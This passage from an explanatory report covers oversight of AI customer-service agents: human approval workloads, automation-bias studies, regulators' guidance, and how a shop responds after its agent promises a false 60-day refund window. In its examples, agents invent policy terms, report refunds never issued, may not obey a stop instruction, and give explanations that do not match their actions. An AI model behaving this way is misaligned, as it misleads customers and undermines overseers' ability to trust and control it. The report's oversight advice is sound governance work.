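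Rodríguez and colleagues suggest going further and having software check, before each reply, whether the agent can satisfy all its current rules at once. If it can't, the software would hand the conversation to a person or use a safe default reply. They have not tested this, and it could be hard for vague rules such as "be helpful". They also warn that attackers could work out an agent's hidden rules from how it refuses. This hardly matters for a public refund policy, but a bank might prefer its agent to say "I can't do that here" rather than explain the bank's security checks.

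Transferring a customer to a person works only if an employee is available. If 5% of 10,000 monthly conversations go to an employee and each takes six minutes, the shop needs 50 hours of staff time a month. The employee should receive the order record and the tool results as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may contain the error. If nobody is available, the agent should tell the customer when someone will reply. IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when it can't reach the person who must approve it.

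### What can a human approver catch?

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, and its examples include making payments and sending communications. A literal reading would cover every refund and every reply to a customer. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent, so a company has to choose which actions to check.

Suppose a retailer's agent proposes 500 refunds a day, and one employee has seven hours to approve them, or about 50 seconds each. If it takes three minutes to read the conversation, open the order and compare it with the policy, the employee can properly check only 140. The retailer could send only refunds above €100 for approval. If those make up a fifth of the total, checking them takes five hours. Many small errors would then go through without review, which is another reason to have a daily limit.

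There is little direct evidence on how often support staff catch an agent's errors under time pressure. The closest experiments come from medicine. In 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their results overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of "automation bias", in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

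A 2023 experiment on mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still judged only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

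Neither experiment involved language models, and a refund is easier to judge than a mammogram. An employee who can see the order date can check whether 30 days have passed, but without it she can judge only whether the agent's request sounds plausible. Gurram's annotators were in this position when they misjudged agents' answers.

A more serious objection to human approval is that a company can require an employee to approve every action, give her too little time and information to find errors, and then blame her for whatever she misses. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The approval step may even make the company less safe if managers loosen other limits because they believe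 someone is checking.

The rule that holds lawyers responsible for their filings is fairer because a lawyer can look up a case and refuse to sign until she has done so. An employee with a target of 500 approvals a day can't do this. To make her meaningfully responsible, the retailer would have to give her the records, enough time and the authority to say no without missing her target.

Blaming her may help a manager inside the company, but it shouldn't help the company much in a dispute with its customers. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reminded firms in November that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Even hurried approvals have some value. Most people would question a €4,000 refund for a coat, although a simple limit in the payment system would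 catch that more cheaply.

Some companies try to reserve people's attention for the actions that need it. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. IMDA describes the result:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
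| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos treats access requests as low-risk because it can reverse them. But if an agent gives the wrong person access to customer data, that person will still know what they saw after the company withdraws the access. A company that copies this scheme should ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

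The way an agent asks for approval also matters. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language before asking an engineer to approve them. This should help engineers who would otherwise approve commands they don't understand, but only if the explanation is correct. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not match what it does. A request to approve a deletion should therefore show the name of the affected database and the number of records, both taken directly from the system.

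IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change the agent's proposals. Low numbers may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, but if only 2% of the proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would also reject only 2%. A company could learn more by inserting proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

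### How far official guidance goes

Most of the official guidance lists precautions for companies to consider. In December 2025, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) suggested that brokerage firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. Its December 2026 report more specifically suggested keeping agents away from systems for trading, payments and account changes, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

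A refund agent under that restriction could collect the details and prepare a refund, but a different system or an employee would have to pay it. The restriction makes sense for a broker, where one mistaken trade could cost a customer her savings. A shop that already limits refunds to the price of the item may decide the extra safety isn't worth the delay.

The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review a refund agent's conversations regularly and to check time limits and amounts in particular. These are the details that an agent can most easily invent without sounding wrong. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks this law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, even if another company designed the agent.

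In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations to have a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly and to make someone responsible for doing so. The framework dates from 2023, before most companies used agents, but FINRA's 2025 report still lists it as a resource.

IMDA suggests that companies could ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them, but this would do little for a deceived customer. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check its overviews.

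### After an error

Suppose a customer sends the shop a screenshot of its assistant promising her a 60-day refund window. The shop checks its policy and finds the promise is false.

The shop should first stop the agent from making the promise again and hold any refunds that the agent has approved but the shop has not yet paid. The agent may be able to keep answering delivery questions while employees handle returns. If an agent is changing records or sending money, staff should withdraw its credentials instead of telling it to stop, since it may not follow the instruction. The shop also needs to decide in advance who can do this, because if only one manager has the authority and she is asleep, the agent may continue all night.

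Before anyone rewrites the prompt, the shop should save a copy of everything that could explain the error, including the trace, the prompt, the policy text, the agent's permissions and the model version. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of a failure. Asking the agent why it made the mistake is a poor substitute for these records, because it can make up the explanation too.

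These records may also matter in court. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jones Walker, advises companies to preserve evidence of an agent's limits, tests and approval steps as they were when it acted. Without that evidence, a company that had sensible controls may be unable to prove it. The note adds that privacy and data retention rules can limit what a company keeps.

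Next, the shop needs to find everyone else who received the false answer. A search for "60 days" would miss "two months", so the shop may need a language model to search by meaning and an employee to check the results. The shop should also search emails and order notes, where the agent may have recorded the false rule for other software to use.

Correcting an error quickly can prevent the damage. Suppose the agent told a customer on day 25 that she had 60 days to return the coat, when she really had 30. If the shop corrects this on day 27, she still has three days to return it, but by day 31 she has missed the deadline. The CMA tells businesses to act especially quickly when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. But its examples describe improving prompts and workflows, which helps only future customers, and don't mention contacting people who have already received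 a wrong answer.

Suppose the shop finds 300 customers with €200 coats, and 120 of them are still inside the real window. A clear message to those 120 could prevent their losses. Honouring the promise to the other 180 would cost at most €36,000, instead of €60,000 for all 300. The shop may have no legal duty to some of the 180, such as those who first asked after day 30. But sorting them into groups takes time, and refusing people who hold a written promise could cost the shop more in lost business. If it honours the promise, it should offer the same terms to everyone in the same position, including those who have not complained.

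If the agent has instead reported refunds that it never issued, the shop can compare the agent's messages with the payment records and issue the missing refunds without waiting for complaints.

A shop that hopes to recover some of the cost from its insurer should get the insurer's consent before promising to pay anyone. It would not normally have to report an invented refund window to a data protection authority, but it might have to report the exposure or loss of customer data. Under EU law, a company generally has 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Deleting customer records can count as a breach even if no outsider has seen them.

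Before switching the refund function back on, the shop should replay the conversations that produced the false promise, several times each, because the agent may answer differently on another attempt. It can then reopen the function to a small share of customers and have someone read those conversations before reopening it to everyone.
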